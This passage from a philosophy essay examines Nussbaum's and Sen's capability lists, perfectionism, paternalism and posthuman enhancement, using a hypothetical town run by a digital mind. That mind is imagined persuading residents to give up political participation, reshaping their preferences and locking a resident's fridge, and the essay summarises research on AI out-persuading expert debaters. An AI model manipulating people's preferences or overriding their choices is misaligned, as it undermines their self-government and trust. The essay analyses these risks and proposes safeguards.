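This reply to Sen is a little hasty, since he asks for claims to survive scrutiny from outside as well as inside, and a council of neighbours has not provided outside scrutiny. But Nussbaum can still ask what makes a discussion unobstructed. Presumably women must be able to attend and speak without being threatened, and they need enough schooling to follow the argument. Anyone who insists on these conditions has put several capabilities on a list before the discussion starts. *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* makes the related objection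 that Sen assumes deliberation is valuable, though no deliberation has produced that judgement.

Nussbaum also separates justifying a list from implementing it. She believes that philosophers can justify one list for the whole world, but that each country should decide whether to implement it. Outsiders may try to persuade a state that ignores the list, but may coerce it only in very grave cases involving crimes against humanity. She points out that the claims of Gandhi and Martin Luther King were justified long before most people accepted them. In her view, a philosopher who makes a radical moral claim is taking part in democracy, because such claims are part of public debate.

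Sen and Nussbaum disagree less than their quarrel suggests. Both want citizens to debate what belongs on the list, and both leave it to citizens to enact it. They differ when citizens have debated and reached a bad answer. If a digital mind has talked every resident of a town out of political participation, Nussbaum can say that the residents are mistaken about what they are owed, while Sen can say so only if something was wrong with the discussion.

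### How Nussbaum justifies the ten

Nussbaum relies mainly on intuitions about what a dignified life requires, and she draws heavily on particular lives. Nussbaum (2014) describes recognizing the importance of an entitlement partly by considering how sexual violence blights lives, and the importance of schooling partly by considering, as Adam Smith did, how its absence deforms people. She then adjusts her intuitions and principles until they fit together, a procedure Rawls called reflective equilibrium.

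The list also has to be something that people with very different beliefs could accept, in what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum therefore leaves out any claim about God, the soul or the ultimate purpose of life, and treats the list as a module that people can attach to whatever else they believe. A Catholic and an atheist can support freedom of conscience for different reasons. They need not support it already, since it is enough that they could come to do so. (Whether the module is really as neutral as this is a large dispute of its own.)

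Nussbaum gives desires a supporting role in justifying the list. She counts only what people want when they are informed, unafraid and treated as equals, as in the women's collectives she visited in India. If women in such groups come to want the things on the list, this supports the list and suggests that people would continue to accept it. *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory* calls her appeal to intuitions the primary justification and her appeal to a procedure an ancillary one.

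The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar objected in 2006 that this method leaves the philosopher in charge, because people contribute evidence but Nussbaum decides which of their desires are informed and which are adaptive. According to the Diversity Reading List, a catalogue of philosophical texts, Jaggar asks whether Nussbaum covertly relies on assumptions about her own moral authority. Jaggar also criticises her for paying too little attention to unequal power, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*. For example, a visiting American professor and a woman who carries bricks are not equally able to correct each other.

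Nussbaum can fairly answer that she publishes her list, invites criticism and has revised it. Someone has to write the first draft under any method. But nobody should give a digital mind the part of the method that Jaggar identified, which is deciding which desires are informed. A mind with that authority could arrive at almost any list and point to contented residents as evidence for it.

### Between the philosopher and the public

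In 2003, the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns proposed conditions that anyone's list should meet, rather than a single list for everybody.

1. State the list explicitly, and discuss and defend it.
2. Explain the method that produced it, and defend that too.
3. Choose a level of abstraction that suits the purpose.
4. If the list is for policy or measurement, draw up an ideal version before a practical one, so that people can see what the second leaves out.
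5. Include everything important, and do not reduce one item to another.

Robeyns used these conditions to make a list of fourteen capabilities for studying gender inequality in Western societies. It includes control over one's time, and domestic work and care, neither of which is a separate item on Nussbaum's list of ten. The fourth condition would be useful in the town, because if a digital mind quietly dropped public meetings as impractical, people could see the omission by comparing the two versions. But a list could meet all five conditions even if the drafters hadn't made up their own minds, because a digital mind could give them its conclusions and coach them to state and defend those conclusions well.

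In *Making Capability Lists*, Claassen (2011) sides with the philosophers. He argues that the democratic position needs some philosophy too, at least a theory of democracy, and that its supporters wrongly assume a philosopher with a list will bypass the democratic process. He even thinks the philosophical position respects democracy more. Ironically, he adds, philosophers who take care to connect their lists to public debates may attract more political complaints, presumably because they then seem to speak on the public's behalf instead of only addressing it.

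Claassen distinguishes two kinds of reason against philosophers making lists. The epistemological kind is that a philosopher may not know enough, and the political kind is that she may not have the right to decide. Both usually apply to human philosophers. Only the political kind might apply to a digital mind, because it could know far more about human needs than the residents do and still have no right to decide what they are owed.

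Morten Fibieger Byskov replies in *Democracy, Philosophy, and the Selection of Capabilities* (2017) that Claassen's side overestimates the need for theory, and that philosophers should look for ways to strengthen democratic selection. David Crocker had already leaned towards Sen in *Ethics of Global Development* (2008), while giving deliberation more structure. He distinguished several grades of participation. At the bottom, people merely belong to a group that decides, or hear about its decisions. In the middle, officials consult them. At the top, they deliberate and decide together. A mind that circulates a draft list and collects comments, however many, has reached only the middle of this scale.

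The town could also combine the methods by having a panel of philosophers and the residents each rate every candidate out of 100, then listing those whose two ratings average at least 50. If the philosophers give political participation 90 and the residents give it 60, it goes on the list with an average of 75. If the residents decided alone, a mind could remove it by lowering their rating by a little over 10 points. Under the combined method, it would have to lower their rating by a little over 50. This makes the list substantially safer, as long as nobody persuades the philosophers to lower their rating too.

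### What people say when asked

Some researchers have asked poor or disadvantaged people what matters. In the late 1990s the economist David Clark surveyed people in a rural village and an urban township in South Africa about what makes a good life. Jobs, housing, education and income were prominent in their answers, along with family, religion and health. Much of this overlaps with the philosophers' lists. But Sen and Nussbaum treat income as a means to other things, while many of the people Clark surveyed evidently thought it deserved a mention in its own right.

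For *Disadvantage* (2007), Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed about a hundred people in Britain and Israel, including disadvantaged people and people who provide services for them. They started from Nussbaum's ten items and added several of their own, such as being able to do good to others. The items most often chosen as important were life, bodily health, bodily integrity, affiliation, control over one's environment, and senses, imagination and thought. The interviews give Nussbaum's list some support, because people in such different circumstances valued so much of it. But the interviewers had suggested the items to them, and a hundred people are too few to represent two countries.

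Practical reason is missing from those six. People may still have valued it, since they were choosing priorities, and people with pressing worries about housing or violence will name those. But a town that kept only the most popular items would have given up its best defence against preference-shaping before the mind said anything.

### An AI persuader against debating champions

There is now good evidence on how well AI systems can change opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either a person or an AI system. Nobody told them which. The researchers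 compared the changes in these ratings with the changes after a chat about something unrelated.

The human persuaders were highly skilled. One group was the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after being coached on the AI system that had beaten them.

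| Persuaders | Number | Shift they produced, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament's best performers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13 points. Of the people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

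The explanation seems to be volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half to write. The AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and only tied with the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at telling accurate claims from false ones, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that their partner had lied.

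In a fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI system increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of these effects wore off. The researchers contacted people again in September 2026, and 2,782 of those from the first three experiments rated their policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

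These were paid volunteers talking to strangers by text about public policy. The results do not show that an AI system can remove a person's wish to attend meetings, as the town's mind did to Ines. They apply more directly to making a list, because people hold opinions and hear arguments about whether political participation belongs on it.

### What a persuader does to each method

In the combined scheme, the residents rated political participation at 60. If they decided alone, and the mind had one conversation with each of them that had the average effect found in the experiments, their rating would fall to about 47 and the item would come off the list. Opinions on a constitutional question may not move as easily as opinions on policy, but a rating of 60 is still uncomfortably close to the cutoff.

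Sen's test would have trouble detecting this, because he was thinking of censors and jailers, and the mind has silenced nobody. It has supplied more information than the rest of the town combined. We could extend his condition to say that a discussion is obstructed when one participant makes claims faster than everyone else can check them. That seems to be in the spirit of what Sen says, though he doesn't say it. His appeal to distant observers helps more, because people in another town may notice what has happened. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. If the same few systems advise both towns, people in the second town are not much of an outside check.

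A list drawn up by experts is open to influence in another way. Ten drafters are an easier target than ten thousand residents for a human lobbyist, but the difference matters less for a digital mind that can hold ten thousand conversations at once. Expertise may not give much protection either. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was only a little smaller among people who already knew more about an issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Drafters would probably also rely on the digital mind for research. If they follow Nussbaum's method, it could influence the list without arguing against any item, by helping them decide which of the residents' desires are adaptive.

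The overlapping consensus is no safer, since a mind could give Catholics a Catholic argument against political participation and atheists a secular one. Nussbaum's approach at least allows a single dissenter to be right when everyone else has changed their minds, but this is useful only if someone remains unpersuaded.

The remaining option is to fix the list in advance, as a constitution does. Nobody can then quickly persuade people to drop it, but it goes out of date. India's drafters in 1947 would have had no reason to include access to the internet. Nussbaum's abstract wording helps because later generations can fill in the details, but it is also easy to reinterpret, and a mind that advises the judges could do so. Nussbaum compares the demands of her list to those of a well-written constitution, and observes that some constitutions, such as North Korea's, do not really guarantee anything.

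### Some possible safeguards

The safeguards below are proposals for protecting a capability list from a persuasive digital mind. They do not come from Sen or Nussbaum, and each would need its own argument.

People could write the list before any digital mind can sway them. The interviews in South Africa, Britain and Israel are valuable partly because they record what people cared about before chatbots could advise them. But it is already late for this if systems in use today can out-argue debating champions. Early drafters would also know the least about life with digital minds, and their list would bind people who never had a say in it.

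**Slow amendment.** The town could require two votes, ten months apart, to remove an item. The evidence that persuasion fades gives this some support. If the mind's conversations lower the residents' rating from 60 to 47, and they keep about 15 per cent of that change, as people did in the experiments, their rating will be back to about 58 by the second vote. But the mind lives with them and can talk to them again the night before that vote. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. So a delay would help much more if the mind also had to avoid discussing the list between votes.

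Delay also holds up capabilities that ought to be on the list. The town could make additions easier than removals, but it would have to account for conflicts between capabilities. A new right to quiet evenings might close the hall as effectively as deleting the right to meet there.

**Human-only ratification.** Only humans would vote on the list, and perhaps only humans would speak in the debate. This answers Natasha's complaint, since nobody imposes the result on the residents. It does little about persuasion, because a resident who has consulted the mind can repeat its arguments in the debate as her own. Even in a controlled experiment, the researchers had to disable copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human persuaders' messages. To keep the mind's arguments out of a town, someone would have to supervise private conversations, which would undermine the free discussion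 the rule is meant to protect.

**A speed limit** would let the mind take part, but only at human length and speed. This proposal has the best experimental support of any of these, because the limit removed AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters. But those debaters are a high standard, and there were only 43 of them, who each had about 25 conversations. The mind could be as persuasive as a champion in every house in the town at once, so the limit would also have to cover the number of conversations.

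**Opposing advisers.** A second digital mind could argue for keeping whatever the first wants to remove. Residents would then hear strong arguments on both sides, which is roughly how courts and election campaigns are supposed to work. The experiments did not test this arrangement, and hearing 37 claims from each side may leave people more confused than informed. A company whose systems serve both sides could also tilt the contest by deciding which positions they will argue for, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out.

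## Does a capability list impose one view of the good life?

Suppose the residents of the ten-activity town adopt Nussbaum's ten items and nobody tampers with them. Two residents still object. Marta belongs to a strict religious community and thinks play wastes the short time people have on earth, so she resents a list that treats it as part of a dignified life. Oskar accepts every item, including health, but objects that the digital mind has started locking his fridge at nine in the evening to keep him healthy.

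Marta objects to perfectionism, the view that some ways of living are objectively better and that politics may promote them. Oskar objects to paternalism, interfering with a person's choices for her own good. The two often go together, but either can occur without the other. Councillors who subsidise opera because they think it is better than television are perfectionists, though they force nobody to listen. A friend who hides a drunk man's car keys is paternalistic but not perfectionist, because he relies only on the man's own wish to get home alive.

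Perfectionism enters the capability approach when someone chooses the items on the list, and paternalism enters later. Claassen (2014) holds in *Capability Paternalism* that the approach is paternalist to the extent that it requires governments to promote functionings instead of the corresponding capabilities.

### The charge of perfectionism

People can do thousands of things, so anyone who lists ten central capabilities needs a standard for choosing them. In 1992 Nussbaum's standard was openly Aristotelian. She asked which things are so important that we would not count a life as human without them, and her answers included food, shelter, mobility, sexual satisfaction and play. That looks very much like a view of the good life. Aiming only to make people able to have or do these things does not obviously remove that view, since it is hard to see why being able to play should matter if playing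 does not.

*Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'* lists Richard Arneson (2000) and the development scholar Séverine Deneulin (2002) among those who consider Sen and Nussbaum perfectionists in disguise. Begon (2017), in *Capabilities for All?*, places Deneulin with the critics who think that Nussbaum's perfectionism leads her to impose her own idea of flourishing, and that she should stop. Arneson is among those who draw the opposite conclusion, that someone with a theory of flourishing should aim at flourishing itself. If what ultimately matters is how well people live, he argues, there is no point in providing a capability that improves nobody's life. A society that follows the capability approach may have to "help" people in ways that do them no good by their own standards.

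Begon replies that Nussbaum's aim is to secure certain opportunities, whether or not they raise anyone's welfare. Capability theorists would think it unjust to deny a woman the vote even if she never intended to use it. On this view, the mind in the town could not cancel an item on the list by changing what people regard as good.

Doing without a list does not avoid the charge of imposing one view of the good life. Sen relies on public discussion instead, but *Sen’s Perfectionist ‘Reason To Value’* points out that this rules out deciding what matters by tradition, authority or religion, as Marta might well prefer to do.

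### Nussbaum's defence, and two contested items

Nussbaum now defends her list as part of political liberalism, Rawls's view that basic political principles should be acceptable to people with different views of the good life. In *Perfectionist Liberalism and Political Liberalism* (2011), she prefers this to a liberalism that endorses one such view. One of her concerns is "expressive subordination", in which a public ranking places some people beneath others. For example, if a government declared that the best life is one of independent choice, a nun who had promised obedience would have reason to feel insulted, even if nobody interfered with her convent.

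Nussbaum therefore asks citizens to accept the list for political purposes only. Marta may still believe that play is a waste of time and teach her children the same. She only has to agree that people should be able to play.

The political theorist Eric Nelson argued in 2008 that many people could not agree even to this. Descartes thought laughter a cruel expression of hatred, and Hobbes thought it vainglory. A misanthrope sees no value in other people's company. A celibate who considers sex sinful may have to pay for someone else's Viagra. Claassen and the philosopher Marcus Düwell added the Humourless Warrior, who has no capacity for humour and is inclined to attack people. He must help fund other people's play while getting no funding for his aggression.

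Begon thinks that most of these cases are weaker than they look, because someone can dislike laughter and still recognise its importance in other people's lives. But she distinguishes two reasons a government could give an atheist for protecting religious expression:

- Religious expression is a good and important human activity, and nobody can live a dignified life without the opportunity for it.
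- Religious expression is part of some reasonable ways of living, so people are entitled to the opportunity.

The first reason implies that an atheist is missing something, but he can accept the second without conceding anything about his own life. Begon argues that Nussbaum has to give the first reason because she selects capabilities by the value of the functionings they lead to.

Nussbaum's defence would work well for play if she could give the second reason instead. Marta can see that her neighbours play, and playing mostly requires some free time and somewhere to spend it.

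The item on other species is more difficult because it singles out one attitude among several, concern for nature, for protection. It can also burden other people. A resident can live with concern for a marsh only if the marsh exists, so the farmer who owns it cannot drain it. He may reasonably ask why his neighbour's love of herons is a matter of justice. It isn't enough to answer that this love is part of some reasonable ways of living, since the same is true of skiing, an example Liberal Currents' *The Capabilities Approach and the Problem of Perfectionism* uses to make this point. Once theorists start naming capabilities, it isn't obvious where they should stop.

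Nussbaum could say that concern for nature is more central to human life than skiing, but that takes her back towards the first reason. She could instead say that many more people care about nature, but then a digital mind could get the item removed by making people care less. So her defence holds for play but is shaky for other species, and the same test would probably show that it holds for only some of the remaining items.

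Claassen later accepted some perfectionism. Liberal Currents describes his "moderate perfectionist" theory, which centres on one capability, navigational agency, roughly the ability to steer one's own way through social life. This gives him a principle for deciding what to leave off the list, but it also commits him to telling people like Marta that everyone needs this ability.

### Exceptions that grow

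Oskar's complaint ought to be easier to answer, because capability theorists promise to promote functionings only as an exception to the rule of promoting capabilities. Claassen tests this promise by collecting what Nussbaum says about exceptions. He derives five categories in which a capability theory more or less has to promote functionings. Nussbaum's own exceptions include compulsory schooling for children and respectful treatment, which nobody may sell for a penny. Two others affect adults' lives more.

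- *Health and safety.* Nussbaum thinks that health has value independently of choice, and that a government may to some extent bypass choice in protecting it. She uses this to defend safety rules and laws against dangerous drugs.
- *Permanent losses.* She would often step in when an adult wants to give up a major capability for good, as in voluntary slavery.

Begon adds that Nussbaum is sometimes willing to promote practical reason and affiliation directly too.

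Claassen warns that some of his categories may expand until the exceptions are no longer exceptional. Oskar's fridge shows how this could happen. Health supports nearly every other capability, sleep supports health, and a large supper at eleven is bad for sleep. Each step is sensible, but together they lead the digital mind to lock up Oskar's cheese. A health ministry would never go this far, because it cannot trace how one man's supper affects his abilities twenty years later. A digital mind perhaps could, so the better it understood people, the more of their lives the exceptions would cover.

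According to Claassen, three decisions determine how far a capability list imposes one view of the good life. One is how high to set the thresholds. A health threshold of being able to walk would probably not justify interfering with Oskar's suppers, but a threshold of being able to run for a bus at seventy might.

A longer list can also let the mind interfere more. Suppose the mind may step in whenever a choice gives someone more than a 5 per cent chance of falling below the threshold for any item on the list, and a hobby carries an independent 1 per cent risk for each item. If the list has three items, the total risk is about 3 per cent and the mind must leave the hobby alone, but if it has ten, the risk is almost 10 per cent and the mind may forbid the hobby.

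Capability theorists must also decide how to treat people who lose a capability through their own choices. If a climber ignores good advice and breaks his back, we could say that he had the capability and lost it by taking a risk he chose. This removes the reason for stopping him from climbing, but it also seems to remove his claim to a wheelchair. Few capability theorists would want that result, and if they insist on the wheelchair, they will be tempted to regulate climbing.

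Brune (2018), in *Capabilitarianism without Paternalism?*, doubts the promise for a more basic reason. Nussbaum hopes to avoid paternalism by separating capabilities from functionings, but Brune argues that the idea of capabilities itself makes the two hard to separate. His argument has some force. Unused abilities fade, so a society that has guaranteed someone an ability for life has a reason to make her practise it.

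### Carter on why capabilities matter

How paternalist a capability theory is also depends on why it values capabilities. Ian Carter examines this in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014). He has distrusted paternalism for a long time. Costella (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, interviewed him about his work, and he recalled his father's delight at finding freedom defined in an East German dictionary as "the recognition of necessity". (By that standard, a resident who has stopped wanting the meeting hall is doing very well.)

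Carter sets out three accounts of how capabilities relate to functionings, each with a different degree of paternalism. He argues that capability theorists drift between them because they fear both paternalism, which leads them to emphasise capabilities, and fetishism, which leads them to emphasise functionings. Fetishism is Sen's charge against Rawls's primary goods, and it could also apply to a theorist who keeps adding opportunities without asking what people get from them.

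The answer affects paternalism. Someone who values being able to eat well only because it leads to eating well has no objection in principle to giving people vegetables without offering them a choice. The more she values the choice, the less she will want to remove it. But even the third account, which Begon describes as the least paternalist, is somewhat paternalist, because it holds that people should have certain specific capabilities. Somebody must first draw up a list of functionings to specify those capabilities.

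Carter himself proposes a fourth account, on which freedom has value whatever it is the freedom to do. He calls this value content-independent or "non-specific". He claims that only this account would remove every trace of paternalism, and that nothing within the capability approach gives its supporters a reason to reject it. Begon explains that, in practice, a society would as far as possible give a person who cannot walk the money for an operation instead of the operation, and let her decide what to do with it.

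Leaving open which freedoms matter does seem to avoid paternalism, because nobody is then steering people towards particular ones. But Begon doubts that people are entitled to freedom as such. She thinks a society owes a sick person a choice of treatments, but not the same sum to spend on a Stradivarius.

Preference-shaping adds a different difficulty. Suppose the mind closes the hall, which costs 10 units a year, and divides that money equally among 1,000 residents. They can spend it as they like, including by pooling it to reopen the hall, but they won't reopen it if the mind has already removed their wish to meet. Ines's sister, whom the mind missed, can't buy a public meeting with her hundredth of a unit. Carter could reply that she has lost an option and therefore some freedom. But he would then have to weigh her loss against everything the others can now buy, and it is doubtful that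 anyone can measure freedom well enough to do that.

### Control over domains of life

Begon would keep a list but remove the view of the good life from it by changing the question that people answer when they draw it up. Instead of asking which functionings a dignified life requires, as Nussbaum does, she asks which domains of life people must be able to control. The capability for bodily health then becomes the power to decide about one's own health and act on the decision, even if doctors would disapprove. A religious conservative, a free-love hippy and a celibate disagree about the value of sexual satisfaction, but each can want control over their own sexual life.

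Begon's main cases are people who cannot perform one of Nussbaum's functionings at all and think their lives are good. Jonas, for example, is an autistic man who finds social interaction and imagining other people's situations very hard. Both are part of affiliation as Nussbaum describes it. (Begon writes as though this were typical of autistic people, but many fit Nussbaum's description comfortably.) Jonas doesn't want to be cured, but he would like people to write to him instead of phoning when they can.

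Nussbaum would first change Jonas's surroundings. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she insists that nearly everyone could perform the central functionings if public spaces were designed to support them. Where that is not enough, she says "we could cure" a condition, because it is good and important for human beings to be able to function in these ways. She was writing about a woman with a profound cognitive disability, and declined to say clearly whether the same reasoning covers Asperger's syndrome, Down's syndrome, blindness or deafness. If it does cover Jonas, he can refuse the treatment, but society will have offered it on the ground that he needs the chance to be rid of his condition to live with dignity. Letting him refuse then means permitting a life that society considers undignified, which shows him little respect.

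Begon would also offer Jonas the treatment, as one option that some people value. But she would say he was also entitled to the means to run his social life in his own way, even if it never resembled Nussbaum's description of affiliation. Similarly, if the aim is to enable a deaf woman to hear, she has had her opportunity once she has been offered a cochlear implant and turned it down. She still has a claim to education in a suitable medium, interpreters and visible traffic signals if the aim is to give her control over her sensory life.

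Nussbaum favours many of these accommodations herself, so on disability she and Begon often differ only in their reasons. They disagree more when people want something that seems harmful. Begon would allow a consenting adult to have a healthy limb amputated, and criticises Nussbaum because she would not.

Begon's account retains some perfectionism. She admits that we can identify the important domains only by thinking about the valuable things people do in them. The Humourless Warrior may take up boxing, which falls under play, but aggression does not get its own domain because people are unlikely to agree that a dignified life requires it. Begon also assumes the value of autonomy. Her only reply to a religious conservative who rejects it is that liberals have to assume it.

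Begon (2015), in *Athletic Policy, Passive Well-Being*, makes the second assumption easier to accept by treating control as a goal for policy rather than an account of what makes a life go well. She can then accept Cohen's point that people also benefit from things they did nothing to bring about, and still ask governments to give people control over their lives instead of just delivering benefits. Marta can agree with this, since she may believe that the best life is one of obedience and still be sure that the town council should not choose whom she obeys.

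For people living with a digital mind, Begon's version is worse than Nussbaum's in one way, but better in that it requires their control to be secure. Begon thinks people should control which options are available to them as well as which ones they take, so a benevolent mind that could close the hall tomorrow would fail her test, as it would fail Pettit's.

But Begon also lets people use their control to give it up. In *Capabilities for All?* she values autonomy only as a means of pursuing one's own idea of the good, and does not assume that people should keep it over time. A mind that had removed Ines's interest in public life could ask her to sign away her say in it, and she would gladly agree. Nussbaum would be inclined to reject that agreement, which would protect Ines through the paternalism that Begon objects to.

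### More substance, more power to override

The same trade-off appears in the wording of individual items. Here are three ways to protect the residents' contact with one another.

| Wording | Could the mind comply after removing the wish to meet? | What could it force on people in the item's name? |
|---|---|---|
| Residents control their own social lives | Yes, and it could close the hall if everyone asked it to | Nothing |
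| Residents are able to meet one another | Yes, but it would have to keep the hall open | Little, unless they were losing the ability |
| Residents meet one another every week | No | Attendance |

More substantial wording is harder to evade but more dangerous to enforce. The mind can satisfy the first wording by changing what people ask for. It can satisfy the last only if people meet, which gives it a reason to force Ines to go to the hall.

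The mind may not need to march her to meetings. If escorting a reluctant resident takes 5 units of effort and giving her a taste for meetings takes 1, the easiest way to comply is to change what she wants. So a list of compulsory functionings would also reward preference-shaping, in the opposite direction. The residents would attend every week and enjoy it, but the mind would have taken control of their preferences in order to protect them.

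Adding practical reason to the list does not solve this if the mind may enforce that too. It could decide that Ines is content at home only because she has not reflected critically, and prescribe an hour of reflection a day until she reached an answer it considered better.

### Limits on the mind alone

A duty to honour the list does not imply a right to enforce it on the people it protects, although the argument so far assumes that it does. A hospital has a duty to offer a patient a blood transfusion, but that duty does not entitle the doctors to force it on her. The list could bind the digital mind in the same way. The mind would have to keep good food, medical care and a hall available to everyone, but it could never interfere with people for not using them, so it would have to give Oskar his cheese back.

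Many of Nussbaum's exceptions work reasonably well in this form. A court can refuse to enforce a slavery contract without restraining the person who signed it, and safety rules can bind the builder rather than the tenant. The conversion is not always complete, because banning surgeons from removing healthy limbs still prevents the patient from getting what he asked for, and Begon would object to it. The rule would allow the mind to protect one person from another. Restraining a violent husband would not be paternalist, because the mind would be doing it for his wife's sake rather than his own good.

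To work against preference-shaping, the rule also needs a clause about consent, like the one in minimum wage laws. A worker may resign or give away all her wages, but she cannot agree with her employer to accept less than the minimum. Likewise, Ines could stay at home for the rest of her life, but neither she nor all the residents together could release the mind from its duty to keep the hall open. People would have the freedom that Begon wants in running their own lives, while their claims against the mind would be as hard to surrender as Nussbaum wants. If the residents sincerely had no use for the hall, they would still have to put up with the expense, which is some loss of control. That loss seems acceptably small when nobody can be sure who produced their indifference.

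This also makes it easier to answer Marta. It is enough if she does not want a digital mind to decide whether anybody plays. She does not have to accept that play belongs in every dignified life, or even in a good one.

The rule does not stop people from losing skills they never use. If the mind could make the residents practise arguing in public, it would have the power that the rule was meant to deny it. The residents could instead require one another to practise, as citizens of many countries require one another to serve on juries. Nussbaum would want a good reason for enforcing a functioning in this way, but at least the people imposing the requirement would also be bound by it.

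## Does the list still apply if human lives change radically?

Suppose the digital mind stops the residents of the ten-activity town from ageing, does all the paid work, runs the courts and the waterworks, and offers to move anyone who likes out of her body and onto a computer. Nussbaum's list still includes a life of "normal length", the right to seek employment and safety from assault. The mind could easily protect some of these, because they would no longer mean much. Sooner or later somebody, quite possibly the mind itself, would suggest updating the list.

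### What ties the list to human limits

The list grew out of Nussbaum's reading of Aristotle. Nussbaum (1987), in *Non-Relative Virtues*, finds two steps in the way he defines a virtue.

1. Pick out a part of life in which nearly everyone has to choose how to act. All people face death, for instance, so "courage" can be the name for facing it well, whatever that turns out to involve.
2. Argue about what it involves. The Greeks once thought that courage was a matter of waving swords around, and later came to a more civic idea of it.

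Aristotle treats thunder in the same way. People named the noise in the clouds before they knew what it was, so someone who thinks Zeus makes it and someone who studies the weather disagree about the same thing. Two cultures with different ideas of courage can likewise argue with each other, because they share the experience the word refers to.

Nussbaum suggests eight shared features of human life from which such arguments can start: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, the reach for understanding, practical reason, a helpless infancy, affiliation and humour. Most of them reappear in the ten capabilities. (Control over one's environment, which matters most for people living with digital minds, has no obvious counterpart among the eight.)

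If virtues matter because humans have limits, removing a limit might make a virtue pointless. Aristotle thought that gods had no use for justice, because they lack the limits that make it necessary. As Nussbaum presents him, Karl Marx thought that several of our virtues are only ways of coping with bad conditions, and would disappear once communism fixed those conditions. Like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, we may have fitted the list to our limits, and perhaps we admire courage only because we have never been able to avoid dying.

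In reply, Nussbaum sorts the limits by how central they are. Without mortality, thought, practical reason, sociability and some dependence on food, drink and other people's help, we would be different beings, and what is good for us would be a different question. She is less sure about private property because people can imagine human life without it, so she leaves open whether generosity with one's possessions belongs among the virtues. She also doubts that anyone gets rid of limits altogether. Abolishing property solves some problems but removes the freedom to give things away, and even a god lacks whatever is valuable in struggling against a limit.

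In 1992 Nussbaum defended her position as a form of essentialism, the view that some features are essential to a human life. She drew these features from the ways people interpret their lives, including the stories they tell, and not from biology. *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities* (Crocker, 2008) describes how her position changed. She had tended to treat the items in her "thick, vague" account of the good life as each necessary and together sufficient. Later she made them more general, so that a person who lacked one of the senses no longer fell short, and presented the list as something that people could accept for political purposes only.

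*Frontiers of Justice* still ties the list to human life through a species norm. What a society owes someone depends on what it is good for human beings to be able to do, not on what that person was born able to do. This protects people with disabilities from low expectations. But the norm becomes awkward to apply if the species is changing. If half of a town has stopped ageing and the other half has not, somebody has to decide which half to base the norm on.

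Human dignity might be a better guide, since it does not obviously depend on ageing or having a job. But Crocker objects that it "does no work" in justifying the particular items, because Nussbaum never shows why dignity requires play, say, or bodily integrity. If he is right, we cannot use dignity to work out how to rewrite those items either. Formosa and Mackenzie, in *Nussbaum, Kant, and the Capabilities Approach to Dignity*, quote a more helpful remark from *Frontiers of Justice*, that the central capabilities are "ways of realizing a life with human dignity". This wording suggests that there could be other ways of realizing such a life.

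### Bostrom's case for becoming posthuman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks most people have good reason to want a radical change. In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond anything a present-day human could attain without new technology. He considers three such capacities: staying healthy and active, thinking, and feeling. He imagines you celebrating your 170th birthday stronger than ever, listening to music as far above Mozart as Mozart is above muzak, and playing a game with your friends that is more fun than anything you did in your first hundred years.

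Much of his argument is about what people already want. They install air bags, pay for schools and drink coffee to stay alert, so they seem to value having more of all three capacities. He sees no reason why further gains should become worthless just beyond the limits of present human ability. He compares us to a tribe that has always lived in one narrow valley. It would be odd for the tribe to assume that everything worth having was in the valley.

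Bostrom knows that some people say otherwise. In one survey he cites, only 27 per cent wanted to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent thought it would be worth living that long even if they had to exercise, watch their diet and avoid alcohol and stress. He suspects that the first question invited people to sound wise about death. He trusts people with experience more, and reports that 41 per cent of a group of hospital patients aged 80 to 98 would not have given up any of their remaining time for better health.

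A capability theorist can agree that the survey answers are unreliable, but should be wary of relying instead on those who have lived the life in question. Old people are good judges of old age as long as nobody has interfered with their judgement. But if a digital mind made the first posthumans, it might also make them pleased with the result. Bostrom concedes that something may not be valuable even if people desire it and the best-placed judges approve of it.

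He also answers the worry that a person would not survive such a change. He points out that a child grows into an adult with quite different abilities, and nobody thinks this is a disaster for the child. He thinks the case for survival is strongest when the change is gradual, the person freely chooses each step, and she keeps her memories, many of her relationships and the use of her old abilities. He also rejects the idea that human nature sets the standard for a good human life. He argues that much of human nature is not respectable, so a trait isn't worth keeping just because it is part of human nature.

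Bostrom's three capacities roughly match the items on Nussbaum's list about life, health, thought and emotions. None of them is comparable to her items on affiliation and control over one's environment, and he deliberately sets aside inequality and conflict between humans and posthumans. So even if he has shown that a posthuman life could be good for the person living it, he has not shown who would be in charge.

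### Does the capability approach forbid, permit or require enhancement?

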